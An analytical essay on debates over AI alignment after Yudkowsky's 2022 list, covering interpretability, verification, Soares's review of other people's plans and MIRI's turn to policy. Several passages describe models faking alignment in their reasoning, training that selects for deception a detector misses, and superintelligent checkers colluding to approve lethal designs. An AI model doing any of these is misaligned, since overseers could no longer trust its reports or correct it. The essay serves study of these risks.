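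Some people hoped that an AI trained only to imitate human writing would think like a human. Yudkowsky replied that writing records only the surface of human thought, and that no dataset contains the rest. He argued that a system that imitated people well enough to be powerful would need its own way of working out what they would write, which need not resemble human thinking.

Researchers have since been able to read more of models' reasoning and internal activity than this suggests. Many models now write out private reasoning before they answer, and in Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, researchers found a model planning in that reasoning to look aligned while pursuing something else. In OpenAI's study of persona features the same year, researchers found a pattern of activity inside a network that they associated with a toxic character. They could make the model behave worse or better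 by turning the pattern up or down.

These results weaken the claim that a network's contents can't be translated into terms people understand. They help less with a system that has reason to mislead the people reading it. Written reasoning is an output that training can shape, and researchers found the toxic pattern in a model that was openly misbehaving, so they knew what they were looking for.

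Yudkowsky argued as early as his April 2022 post that detecting a problem in an AI does not show people how to fix it. In the post, managers receive a warning about their AI while rivals press ahead, and nobody knows how to build one without the problem.

Finding a problem does help people look for a fix, though. In OpenAI's experiment, the researchers could see whether an attempted fix had changed the pattern as well as the behaviour. A warning might also persuade rivals or governments to stop, particularly if outsiders could verify it. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on his assumption that competition leaves no time to use the findings.

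His last claim is that training against a detector partly teaches an AI to avoid detection. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways for a network to learn some task. In 900 of them the network is honest, in 95 it is dishonest in a way the detector catches, and in five it is dishonest in a way the detector misses. Without the detector, the chance of dishonesty is 10%. If training rules out everything the detector catches, 905 ways remain and the chance of dishonesty falls to about 0.55%. That is a large improvement, but the detector finds nothing in any of the remaining cases, including the five dishonest ones.

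The result gets worse if dishonesty also earns a higher reward on the task, because training then favours the five bad ways over the honest ones. If developers discard every model that sets off a detector and train another, they apply the same selection more slowly. They can reduce the problem by keeping one detector out of training and using it only to measure the result, but that detector becomes less independent each time they change the training in response to it.

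Soares was friendlier to interpretability than Yudkowsky's list might suggest. He wanted more people to work on it and thought it would probably help other plans succeed. But he thought it could solve the central problem by itself only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the AI became generally capable, the AI's design made it easy to direct the AI toward a chosen goal, and people understood the AI well enough to do this. He doubted all three, and thought the field was aiming at more modest targets.

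John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies how minds form concepts, listed his own demanding requirements for interpretability tools in the comments. The tools should survive changes in a network's design and in how it represents the world. They should connect structures in the network to things people understand by more than a loose correlation. They should also guarantee that no dangerous thinking bypasses the parts people can read. Wentworth added that understanding each of a hundred parts separately doesn't amount to understanding the whole. People still find neural networks mysterious even though the individual units are very simple.

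Another commenter asked how interpretability could help when most of the planning happens outside the network being inspected. An AI might persuade a more capable system to carry out a task, or build a successor that does most of the thinking. People who could read only the original network would see very little of the plan.

### Is checking work easier than doing it?

Yudkowsky doubts that people who can't tell whether an AI is trustworthy could rely on checking what it produces instead. He argues that a very capable AI considers options its operators never thought of, and that nobody understands the world well enough to trace all the consequences of its outputs in advance. He concludes that no plan an AGI produces can both save the world and be simple enough for people to verify before they carry it out.

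He compares people inspecting such a plan to people in the thirteenth century looking at an air conditioner's design. They could see every part and still not know why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physics they hadn't discovered. People understand human minds even less well than physics, so he expects an AI to find ways of influencing people that they couldn't recognise beforehand.

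Christiano disagreed in his June 2022 reply to the list. He argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every area of research, and that AI systems could help with alignment research before they became dangerous. He thought people would need to verify many smaller contributions rather than a plan for overpowering every other AI project.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Mathematicians routinely follow proofs they could not have discovered. Yudkowsky says that an AI whose plans you can fully understand must be weaker than you in that domain, but this is false of proofs.

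Plans that act on the world can be hard to check. A person who reads the formula of a new drug can't tell whether it will cause harm in twenty years, and may have to wait that long to find out. Deliberate deception makes checking harder still. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the faults that an honest programmer makes by accident. A dishonest programmer who knows what the reviewer overlooks can introduce only faults of that kind, so the reviewer's record with honest work doesn't show how many deliberate faults they would catch.

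Alignment research falls between proofs and drugs in how easy it is to check. People can check a theorem, rerun an experiment and look for errors in code, but they can't safely test whether a method works on a superintelligence. An AI might hand over a hundred sound results and a persuasive argument that they apply to far more capable systems, and people would be least able to verify the argument. Christiano's point is strong for the results but weaker for the argument.

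The post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision and that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. But it rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism and considers the problem solvable, because researchers can do real experiments on it as models improve. It objects that too little effort was going into alignment and that the field was, in its view, nowhere near on track. One estimate at the time put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300.

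### Who else would the assistants help?

OpenAI hoped to train an AI research assistant for its alignment team. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that if an AI system can do useful alignment research before it is dangerous, it can probably do other research too, so the assistant could also speed up the rest of the company's work on AGI. The post argues that building an aligned AGI is probably much harder than building an unaligned one, so it would be surprising if the assistant helped safety research more than it helped everything else.

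An AI assistant that speeds up alignment research and AGI research equally doesn't change which finishes first. If alignment needs 30 more years at the present pace and AGI needs 10, tripling the speed of both cuts these to 10 years and 3.3 years, so AGI still arrives first. For both to finish at the same time, the assistant would have to speed up alignment research three times as much as it speeds up AGI research.

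The author allows that a tool that helped the rest of the company more could still do good overall, depending on what kinds of work alignment requires. For instance, most of the 30 years might consist of tedious experiments that an AI can run in parallel. Developers could also choose to put most of their assistants on safety, but that is a decision about how to use the technology, and competition might not let them make it.

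Yudkowsky worries about collusion, as well as speed, when one AI checks another's work. If people can't verify an AI's design themselves, they might ask a second AI with different goals to look for faults. He imagines a designer that secretly wants to make staples and a checker that secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved its design. If the checker could verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it would do better by approving a lethal design than by reporting it.

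Yudkowsky expects a world with 20 superintelligences to end with all 20 cooperating with each other but not with humanity. He argues that people couldn't join the bargain because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so nobody could make a commitment that depended on whether people had verified that code.

Yudkowsky himself limits this argument by excluding human-level intelligences from such deals. Systems that can't verify each other's commitments would have to trust each other, and developers could reward the checker for every fault it exposed. Christiano's plan uses AI systems at about human level, so the staple-maker's bargain doesn't directly apply to it.

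Adding more checkers helps less when they share blind spots. If each checker misses 10% of faults, three that make independent mistakes together miss only 0.1%. But if similar training has given all three the same blind spot, they miss the same 10% and the extra two add nothing. Full independence is unlikely because developers train their models on much of the same data by similar methods. Developers could measure how much the checkers' mistakes overlap by planting known faults and counting how often different checkers miss the same ones.

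### Soares's review of other people's plans

In a July 2022 review, Soares asked whether anyone was working on the sharp left turn, the point at which he expected an AI's abilities to become general but its good behaviour not to keep up. He wrote the review as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He checked only a few of the conversations with the researchers themselves. He also stressed that solving this problem would be necessary but not sufficient, and that he admired everyone who had tried.

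| Plan, and the person Soares linked it with | His main objection |
|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | It doesn't explain how to get truthfulness in or keep it there |
| Train a second system to report what the AI knows (Ryan Greenblatt) | The reporter may stop understanding the AI at the crucial moment |
| Use many narrow AI services (Eric Drexler) | They will be too weak, or one of them will contain the whole problem |
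| Find and publish a training method that yields capable, aligned AI (Evan Hubinger) | It assumes that somebody has already found the solution |
| Train carefully and watch for inner misalignment (Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah) | It gives no reason for goals to carry over with abilities |
| Reward the right outcomes at every step (Vivek Hebbar) | Many abilities will come from outside training |
| Find the natural format of concepts (John Wentworth) | It addresses the problem, but its main hypothesis is probably wrong |
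| Interpretability (Neel Nanda) | It is valuable but aims too low to solve the problem |
| Extend learned concepts to new situations (Stuart Armstrong) | It doesn't show how to give a very capable AI a chosen goal |
| Get developers or governments to cooperate (Andrew Critch) | It would relieve pressure, but somebody would still need a solution |

Soares also doubted there was time to raise a generation of unusually intelligent children. He agreed that low impact and deference to operators might be an easier target than full human values, but said developers would still need to know how to build an AI with those properties.

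Soares compared the truthfulness plan with a simpler task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, whereas truthfulness involves what the operators believe and which ways of informing them would be manipulative. He thought nobody knew how to make an AI keep pursuing even the diamond goal after the sharp left turn. Making an AI keep telling the truth would require solving that problem and a harder one.

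Soares counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that addressed part of the central problem, and one or two others that might address it if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. About two more could make AI slightly safer if someone else solved that problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He had little hope even for the MIRI-supported work, because he expected it to take a century at the pace of the previous decade. He had also tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

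He would start to think the odds might be favourable if 200 people were pursuing 100 largely unrelated approaches, even if he found each one as unpromising as Wentworth's. This makes sense if each approach has an independent 1% chance of success, because 100 of them would then give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with about 5% for five.

The count depends heavily on Soares's view of the problem. Several of the nine approaches come from people who doubt that the sharp left turn will happen, so the count partly measures how many researchers disagree with him. He also notes that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would help with this problem, which helps explain why MIRI's researchers do well in his review.

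### How did the researchers answer?

The longest reply came from Christiano, whose research centre was developing the plan in the table's second row. The centre calls the problem eliciting latent knowledge. It plans to train a second model, the reporter, alongside the main AI and update it at every step so that it keeps describing what the AI knows. Soares objected that an AI might gain abilities other than through gradient descent, as humans did through culture, and that the reporter might not understand the AI's new concepts. If the reporter became clever enough to understand them, people would have a second powerful system whose honesty they had to guarantee.

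Christiano said he had already considered other ways problems could arise. An AI might search for good plans internally, learn to choose better ways of thinking, or invent new algorithms that carry their own risks. Patterns of thought that gain influence might also spread inside it, as traits do under natural selection. He thought some of these were real difficulties but saw no reason to believe any was fatal. In his view, an AI that was aligned before it started improving its own thinking would want to stay aligned and would work on the problem too.

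Christiano mainly objected that Soares was too vague. Christiano's team would write down a specific way an AI might think, ask whether the reporter would still work, and add every failure to a list of problems to solve. He wanted Soares to describe what the AI would be computing after the sharp left turn and why the reporter would then fail. He wrote that he probably understood MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside it and still couldn't tell what Soares meant.

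Wentworth sided with Soares at first. He argued that researchers who work only on difficulties they can state clearly will miss the others, and that stating the problem clearly may be the hardest part. Christiano answered with a comparison to cryptography. He said engineers who learn that an attacker can intercept and alter messages should fix that weakness, even though security has many others, because they learn about the general problem from specific attacks. He added that the sharp left turn didn't summarise a series of observed failures, since existing plans failed for simpler reasons. Wentworth basically accepted this.

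Shah agreed that his approach did little about the scenario Soares described, but he thought that scenario unlikely. He planned to strengthen human oversight as much as possible, so that developers could detect problems in an AI's reasoning as well as its results. He thought that if advanced capability could take many forms, strong oversight might influence which one developed. Ngo worried for the same reasons as Soares but objected to his confidence, giving Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

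Others replied to correct misunderstandings. The person who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the truthful AI paper said that nobody had offered truthfulness as a solution to the central problem. Armstrong said that Soares had focused on a minor feature, in which the AI asks people about ambiguous cases. His team wanted the AI to generate many possible extensions of its goal, including some that people would survive, and then choose among those. He admitted that the results so far were simple, and found it depressing that they seemed to be the best available.

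Commenters also disputed the diamond test. One expected ordinary training to produce a diamond-maker fairly easily, because diamond is a natural concept that survives changes in physical theory, but thought human values were far more fragile. Another warned that researchers who feel sure what a solution must look like may dismiss all work that doesn't match.

Soares shows that most plans would fail if an AI's abilities suddenly became general through some process that training didn't control. He had asked for objections, and the best of them show that he needed to describe that process in enough detail for a researcher to test a plan against it, which his review doesn't do. But Shah and Ngo don't claim that their methods would work if this happened. They are optimistic mostly because they think it probably won't, and Ngo's 20% is a high chance to have no plan for.

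## Why did MIRI move its main effort to policy and communication?

Soares's review left him with little hope for anyone's research, including the work MIRI paid for, but MIRI did not turn to politics straight away. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking with other researchers and writing up its views. Until 2023 its leaders thought an enforced international halt was even less likely than an alignment breakthrough. They expected that if anything stopped the spread of AGI, it would be an aligned AI.

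### Two changes of mind

In its January 2024 update, MIRI said it had moved its main effort to policy and communication because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that governments would act. Bourgon still wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

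Some invented figures show how this could justify a switch. Suppose MIRI had given research a 2% chance of saving the world and a halt a 0.5% chance, then lowered the figure for research to 1% and raised the figure for a halt to 2%. A halt would now be more likely to work than research, and the total chance would have risen from about 2.5% to about 3%. That would fit Bourgon's remark that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier.

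An organisation also has to ask how much its own work would change each approach's chance of success. MIRI's leaders considered the results of several years of its research largely a failure, but its communication work had a few early successes that surprised MIRI.

### The evidence from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly gained 100 million users within two months (MIRI, *May 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). The model behind it, GPT-3.5, and its successor, GPT-4, were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. These people came to think it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms, and so without a long wait for a missing discovery.

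The autumn 2023 staff poll, in which the median estimate was nine years to AGI, supports the same conclusion. Soares had expected even the research he liked best to take a century at its recent pace, which would be too late by the median estimate and also by one colleague's estimate of 52 years. Bourgon mentioned the poll only in a footnote, to explain what MIRI meant by "soon". The poll records the opinions of people who had chosen to work at MIRI, so it is better evidence of why they acted than of when AGI will arrive.

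Bourgon repeated MIRI's older complaint that most of the field was avoiding the core difficulties, but he didn't cite a new experiment or a newly refuted proposal. On the evidence he gave, MIRI's technical outlook got worse in 2023 mainly because there seemed to be less time.

The evidence for political hope came from how people responded to Yudkowsky's public statements in early 2023. In February he gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. Stewart reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI was surprised by how sensibly many non-specialists reacted. Someone from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such messages, commented on the update that the group had measured the article's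 effect on readers and found the numbers "pretty good".

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, also warned publicly about the danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

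In December US senators invited Bourgon and 15 others to a forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking for everyone's "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster. Bourgon wrote that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

These events showed that people were paying attention, but attention didn't commit them to act. A senator can ask about doomsday without voting for any legislation, and the executives who signed the statement went on building more capable AI. The events still gave MIRI some reason to change its mind, because it had expected much less. Bourgon also argued that policy work could be useful even if governments didn't agree soon, because they could build on it if a major AI disaster short of extinction later alarmed them.

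### The halt and the off switch

MIRI's first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon wanted the halt to last until people understood the science far better and could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users.

If governments weren't willing to stop, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch". In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI defined this as international controls on computing power, strong enough to halt any dangerous AI project, with procedures for using them quickly. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips. A government that already knows where the chips are and has the legal power to order a shutdown can act much faster than one that must first find them.

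The off switch should appeal to people who are more hopeful about alignment than MIRI, since it doesn't commit them to stopping anything. But it only works if somebody decides to use it in time. Duleba wrote in the same document that nobody could really demonstrate the capabilities that worried MIRI most, and that by the time somebody could, it would be too late. If she is right, governments may never see the evidence that would persuade them to use the switch.

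This helps explain why the switch was only a fallback and why Duleba asked for much more. She wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster. She feared that political bargaining would reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise, so she wanted policymakers to understand the danger well enough to insist on strong laws.

Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She answered that many other organisations already took that cautious approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when somebody was manipulating them, and that only the full argument could justify such drastic measures.

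Duleba mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with a national security background, and the general public. She didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and didn't think she had to. MIRI would not organise protests, and it wanted to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who was already short of time.

In June 2024 Bensinger argued against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to win a race to superintelligence. According to MIRI, Bensinger proposed that the United States instead lead an international alliance to halt progress.

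### Had Yudkowsky already ruled this out?

In item 4 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. Two years later, MIRI was campaigning for something very like that worldwide stop.

The two positions don't contradict each other. Item 4 describes what a successful halt would require, and MIRI later set out to achieve one. But MIRI had changed its estimate of what governments might agree to. In 2021 Yudkowsky had ruled out the possibility that humanity would agree not to build AGI. By 2024 MIRI considered such an agreement very unlikely, but worth most of its effort.

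MIRI still believed that voluntary restraint by a few companies could not work, so it wanted the halt to be worldwide and enforced. It also retained some preference for a technical solution, if one could be found. In the comments on the January update, a staff member wrote that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. The same person would have been much less keen on government intervention without assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time.

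It is less clear that the halt would meet item 4's own standard. A ban on large training runs limits how people use chips, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from making better chips or finding better algorithms. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 100 times as much computing as the law allows in one training run, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. After about 6.6 years, somebody could build it legally. If each halving took two years, that would take about 13 years.

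Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate, as Yudkowsky proposed in TIME. But if they started with a limit equivalent to 10,000 chips and halved it ten times, they would have to police groups of about ten chips, which are much easier to hide. They could also restrict the research that produces better algorithms. The draft agreement that MIRI's governance researchers published in 2025 would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, which brings it closer to what item 4 requires. It would also be harder to enforce than a limit on training runs alone, because research is harder to detect than a data centre.

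Even a halt that some developers evaded could be very valuable if people used the time well. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to use it to enhance human intelligence, and other supporters of a pause would use it for alignment research.

Supporting a pause doesn't require MIRI's technical pessimism. One commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought it was probably overconfident about how hard alignment would be. The commenter still saw about a 50% chance that an alignment failure would destroy most of the future's value, and about a 50% chance of losing that value even if alignment succeeded. Assuming any alignment failure would have that result, the total risk is about 75%. The commenter thought these odds more than justified a pause.

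### What became of the research?

The January 2024 update listed research as MIRI's third objective. This research included technical alignment work, though MIRI had become more pessimistic that the work would succeed unless policy allowed more time for it. Bourgon said MIRI would continue its alignment programmes and expand the research team.

In April MIRI announced a technical governance team. It began with two people, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and aimed to grow to five to eight by the end of the year. The team would study how regulation could work in practice and examine proposals such as responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous.

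The agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners, left MIRI at the end of June. According to the newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more doubtful that it would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

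Abram Demski, one of its members, described the aftermath in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had been out of a job for a little over a month but planned to continue the research. His main question was when an AI that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. More broadly, he wanted to know when one intelligence can justifiably trust another, including when people can justifiably trust an AI.

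Demski also criticised MIRI's secrecy, which he thought had slowed research considerably by cutting it off from outside feedback. Staff had assumed that if they discovered something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew what. If he is right, MIRI's disappointing results are partly due to its methods, and are weaker evidence that the problem is intractable. In 2020 Soares could not say whether poor execution had caused the failure of the 2017 programme, most of which was secret.

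One reader thought it strange to campaign for a pause while dropping the research that a pause would give people time to do. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The leadership thought it was good that agent foundations research existed, but didn't have enough hope in it to keep funding it. That lack of hope explains the decision but doesn't fully answer the reader's objection, because MIRI's published reason was a shortage of time, which a successful pause would remove.

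Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. This reader concluded that the researchers would do better in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had lost hope in their work.

In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI said it began pulling back from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving to public awareness and governance in 2023. The 2024 posts mostly announced a change that was well under way. MIRI still supported some alignment research, but it now said that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and didn't know how many of its alignment research donors would also fund a political campaign.

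A reader on the EA Forum complained that the update contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that it was light on details, and said much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and starting long projects. They added that it was reasonable for donors to wait.

### Thiergart's dissent

In her note to the January update, Thiergart accepted that a push for effective regulation could help in the short term. But she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to have more staff doing experimental work.

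She particularly wanted research that regulators could use, on how to write safety standards based on measurements and how to make those measurements scientifically sound. She considered this a priority for the next one to two years and thought some of the work should come from organisations outside the AI companies. MIRI's theoretical experience might help.

Thiergart also disagreed about whom to persuade. MIRI's leaders planned to address the public with largely philosophical arguments. She thought there was a greater shortage of strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, written for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

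MIRI adopted part of her programme when it gave her a technical governance team. The remaining dispute was about emphasis, and it depended on how much regulation is worth having. A good safety standard is valuable to someone who thinks developers could meet it and build superintelligence safely. Duleba thought nothing short of a shutdown would be enough, so she saw a standard as useful mainly if it helped bring about a shutdown.

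### Did MIRI discourage other researchers?

The most detailed complaint about the new strategy came from a commenter who thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter therefore saw their failure as weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

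The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time. Such a field can seem stuck until somebody finds the right concepts, and then move quickly. The commenter worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from trying.

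Soares had asked for much the same thing in 2022, saying that 100 largely unrelated approaches would give him real hope. The complaint is that MIRI's pessimism made such variety less likely. A researcher MIRI had once funded later wrote that when MIRI gave up on its own programme, many people concluded that all similar mathematical approaches were doomed.

MIRI had not told people to stop working on alignment. In April 2022, Bensinger recommended that more people try to solve it, especially in new ways, even if they started out pessimistic. Bourgon wrote in the January update that giving up would be a mistake. Neither remark shows how the overall message affected people. Nobody in these discussions counted the researchers who left or never started, and the few who described their own reactions gave conflicting accounts.

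Another commenter worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and the field then seemed to make progress, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress wasn't real. A reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. The MIRI staff member agreed, and added that policymakers can fairly easily confirm that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but that it is much harder for them to check a claim that the solution is generations away. MIRI therefore didn't rest its public case entirely on that claim.

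Seth Herd, who works on alignment and is more hopeful about it than MIRI, raised another problem in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*. People who want a shutdown will say that alignment is nearly hopeless, while people who want more research will say that it is achievable. The public may ignore all the experts because they contradict one another. As a compromise, Herd suggested that everyone work on alignment and slow AI down as much as they can, though he saw almost no chance of a complete stop.

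One reply pointed out that a person's view of alignment doesn't determine their view of government. Someone fairly hopeful about alignment might still want governments to end the race between companies, while someone very pessimistic might expect governments to make matters worse. People on both sides of the technical dispute could therefore support the same law.

### From the book to the politics of 2026

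Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. The economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon all endorsed it. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and later a fuller draft of an international agreement.

Its staff also made the argument to governments. Late in 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a member of the governance team spoke to the scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. The team had also joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. MIRI said members of the US Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking, but admitted it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action. That year it spent about $7.1 million, ran its first fundraiser in six years,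 and continued a small amount of its own alignment research.

Two company leaders who had signed the extinction statement went further in 2026. OpenAI asked for shared safety standards, and Amodei asked for laws to block powerful models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. These requests go well beyond anything Bourgon could point to in January 2024.

Amodei's rule is still not what MIRI wanted, because it lets development continue whenever a company shows that its safety measures are good enough, and Amodei opposed a general stop. MIRI thinks nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe. If regulators agreed with MIRI, the rule would work much like a halt once models reached a high enough threshold, but if they accepted good results on existing tests, it would allow the systems MIRI fears. Either way, regulators would need to know who was training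 large models and have the power to stop them, so adopting the rule would require a government to build much of MIRI's off switch.

Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow AI down was discouraging for anyone who wanted a halt. An agreement among major powers can't achieve what MIRI wants without the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

In June 2024 a critic predicted that MIRI would get its shutdown only after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten everyone, and doubted that campaigning would make much difference by then. The break-ins of 2026 were a mild warning of this kind. OpenAI quickly changed what it was doing, but the president wasn't persuaded. A worse accident might change the president's mind, and officials would then have a draft agreement to start from, which they didn't have in 2023.

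So far, events have fitted Thiergart's forecast better than the hopes of MIRI's leaders. She expected influence on AI companies to achieve more than regulation between 2024 and the beginning of 2027, and the clearest slowdowns in that period were ones the companies imposed on themselves. There is no evidence that MIRI caused them. They also lasted only weeks, while the halt MIRI wants would have to last until people understood AI far better than they do now.

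## What did the authors say could change their judgment, and can it be tested?

MIRI wanted the halt it called for to last until people's understanding of AI had "drastically changed", so somebody would have to recognise that change. MIRI's leaders named a few developments that would give them more hope, and the obstacles they described suggest others. Where Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a method for doing something, finding one that works would remove that part of his case, though he never promised that it would change his mind.

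| Development | Stated or inferred | What people would observe | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive model violation | Stated: Yudkowsky, 2021 and 2022 | A surprise showing that his picture of the problem is wrong in a hopeful direction | Disputed |
| More people doing foundational work | Stated: Yudkowsky's "another 10" Christianos, 2021; Soares's 100 unrelated approaches, 2022 | Many researchers with original ideas and different assumptions | Not clearly; a commenter in 2024 counted 10 to 20 people who had ever tried |
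| A trustworthy closed project | Stated: Yudkowsky, 2021 | A team able to run large experiments without publishing them | Not in 2021, by his account |
| Enhanced humans taking over the problem | Stated: Soares and Yudkowsky, 2024 | Much more intelligent people working on alignment | No |
| A halt long enough for understanding to change | Stated: MIRI, 2024 | An enforced international agreement, then a large scientific advance | No; some companies paused for weeks |
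| A way to install or verify chosen inner properties | Inferred: item 17 of the list | A general method for giving a network a particular goal and checking that it is there | Partly; researchers can detect and adjust some traits |
| A coherent account of an agent that accepts shutdown | Inferred: item 23 | A design that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it | Harms has a proposal, almost untested by October 2025 |
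| A written plan that survives criticism | Inferred: items 42 and 43 | A public plan in which informed critics find no fatal flaw | Plans exist, but none has won general agreement |

Ten more researchers or a halt agreed by governments would improve people's chances of solving alignment without showing that Yudkowsky is wrong about training, corrigibility or how hard the problem is. Only a positive model violation and the three inferred developments would test his technical reasoning. The authors therefore said very little outright about which technical result would change their minds.

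### What Yudkowsky meant by a miracle

Yudkowsky sometimes calls a positive model violation a "miracle", by which he means a welcome surprise that breaks some assumption in his model, not an event with a negligible chance of happening. He can't say which assumption, because if he knew, he would already have changed the model. In the 2021 chat he recommended preparing for good news in general by doing sensible work while assuming that none will come.

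This is reasonable advice but a poor test, because if nobody says beforehand what would count as a miracle, the authors can treat almost any good news as something their model already allowed. As a partial remedy, Bensinger suggested in April 2022 that people think about the more plausible miracles and work out what future evidence should make them quickly believe in one. He also wanted teams such as Redwood Research to be ready to run the necessary experiments.

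Yudkowsky did name one possibility, in item 41 of his list. He thought it a bad sign that after 21 years he was still the person writing such a list. He suggested that other people might understand all of it but be unable to write it up clearly, though he wasn't particularly hopeful. To test this, somebody would have had to ask researchers for their own lists before he published his, because anyone who produces a similar list now may have learned it from him.

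His wish for ten more people like Christiano is also hard to use as a test, because he valued Christiano's attempt but thought the foundational ideas behind it were all wrong. Later in 2022, Bensinger said such attempts might bring MIRI's leaders back to research if hundreds of people tried hundreds of approaches and much of the field then moved to whichever had done best. Bensinger preferred an unlikely idea that would help if it worked over a safer one that depended on optimistic assumptions.

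Yudkowsky had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments, though he called the ideas stupid. He would have needed fairly large projects to pursue them, staffed by trustworthy people who didn't publish their results. He knew of no such project and wasn't sure how to create one, but he thought people would probably need one to take advantage of any miracle.

MIRI had once described success much more concretely. In an outline of how the arrival of AGI might go well, it imagined a well-run project with a big enough lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety. The developers would be able to explain what all the powerful computation in their system was doing. They would state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that the system was safe, and would change the system only in ways that kept it understandable. MIRI said no existing project met these conditions, but projects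 could come to meet them.

This is a more useful standard than an unspecified miracle, because outsiders could ask a company for such an explanation and look for gaps in it. Researchers can now explain some parts of a network, but they are far from accounting for everything a frontier model does.

### Fifteen stories with a good ending

Yudkowsky's most detailed list of ways he might be wrong is in a question he posted in 2023 on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will be if things go well, and Yudkowsky wrote fifteen of the possible answers.

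Option C almost directly contradicts his 2022 list. In it, aligning an AI on the first critical try with ordinary methods is easier, safer and faster than he predicts, and the leading developers finish before their rivals catch up. In option J, developers train an AI on human data, reward it for being nice, and this just works. In option I, progress is so gradual that earlier discoveries always carry over to the next dangerous problem. In option M, AI systems successfully do alignment research for people.

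At some point after July 2025, when the question had 593 traders, these four options together stood at 55%. The two options in which humanity delays AI, either to solve alignment first or to enhance people, together stood at 9%. These figures are conditional on a good outcome. Someone who accepted them all but gave a good outcome a 10% chance would give option J, at 19%, an overall chance of 1.9%.

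The prices also varied a good deal. Option I was at 8% when the Manifold question had 559 traders, and it later reached 18%. A new and more easily aligned kind of AI was at 20% in a copy of the question with only 13 traders, compared with 6% in the main one. Traders have little to gain from careful research because nobody can collect until the far future has turned out well and people agree on why.

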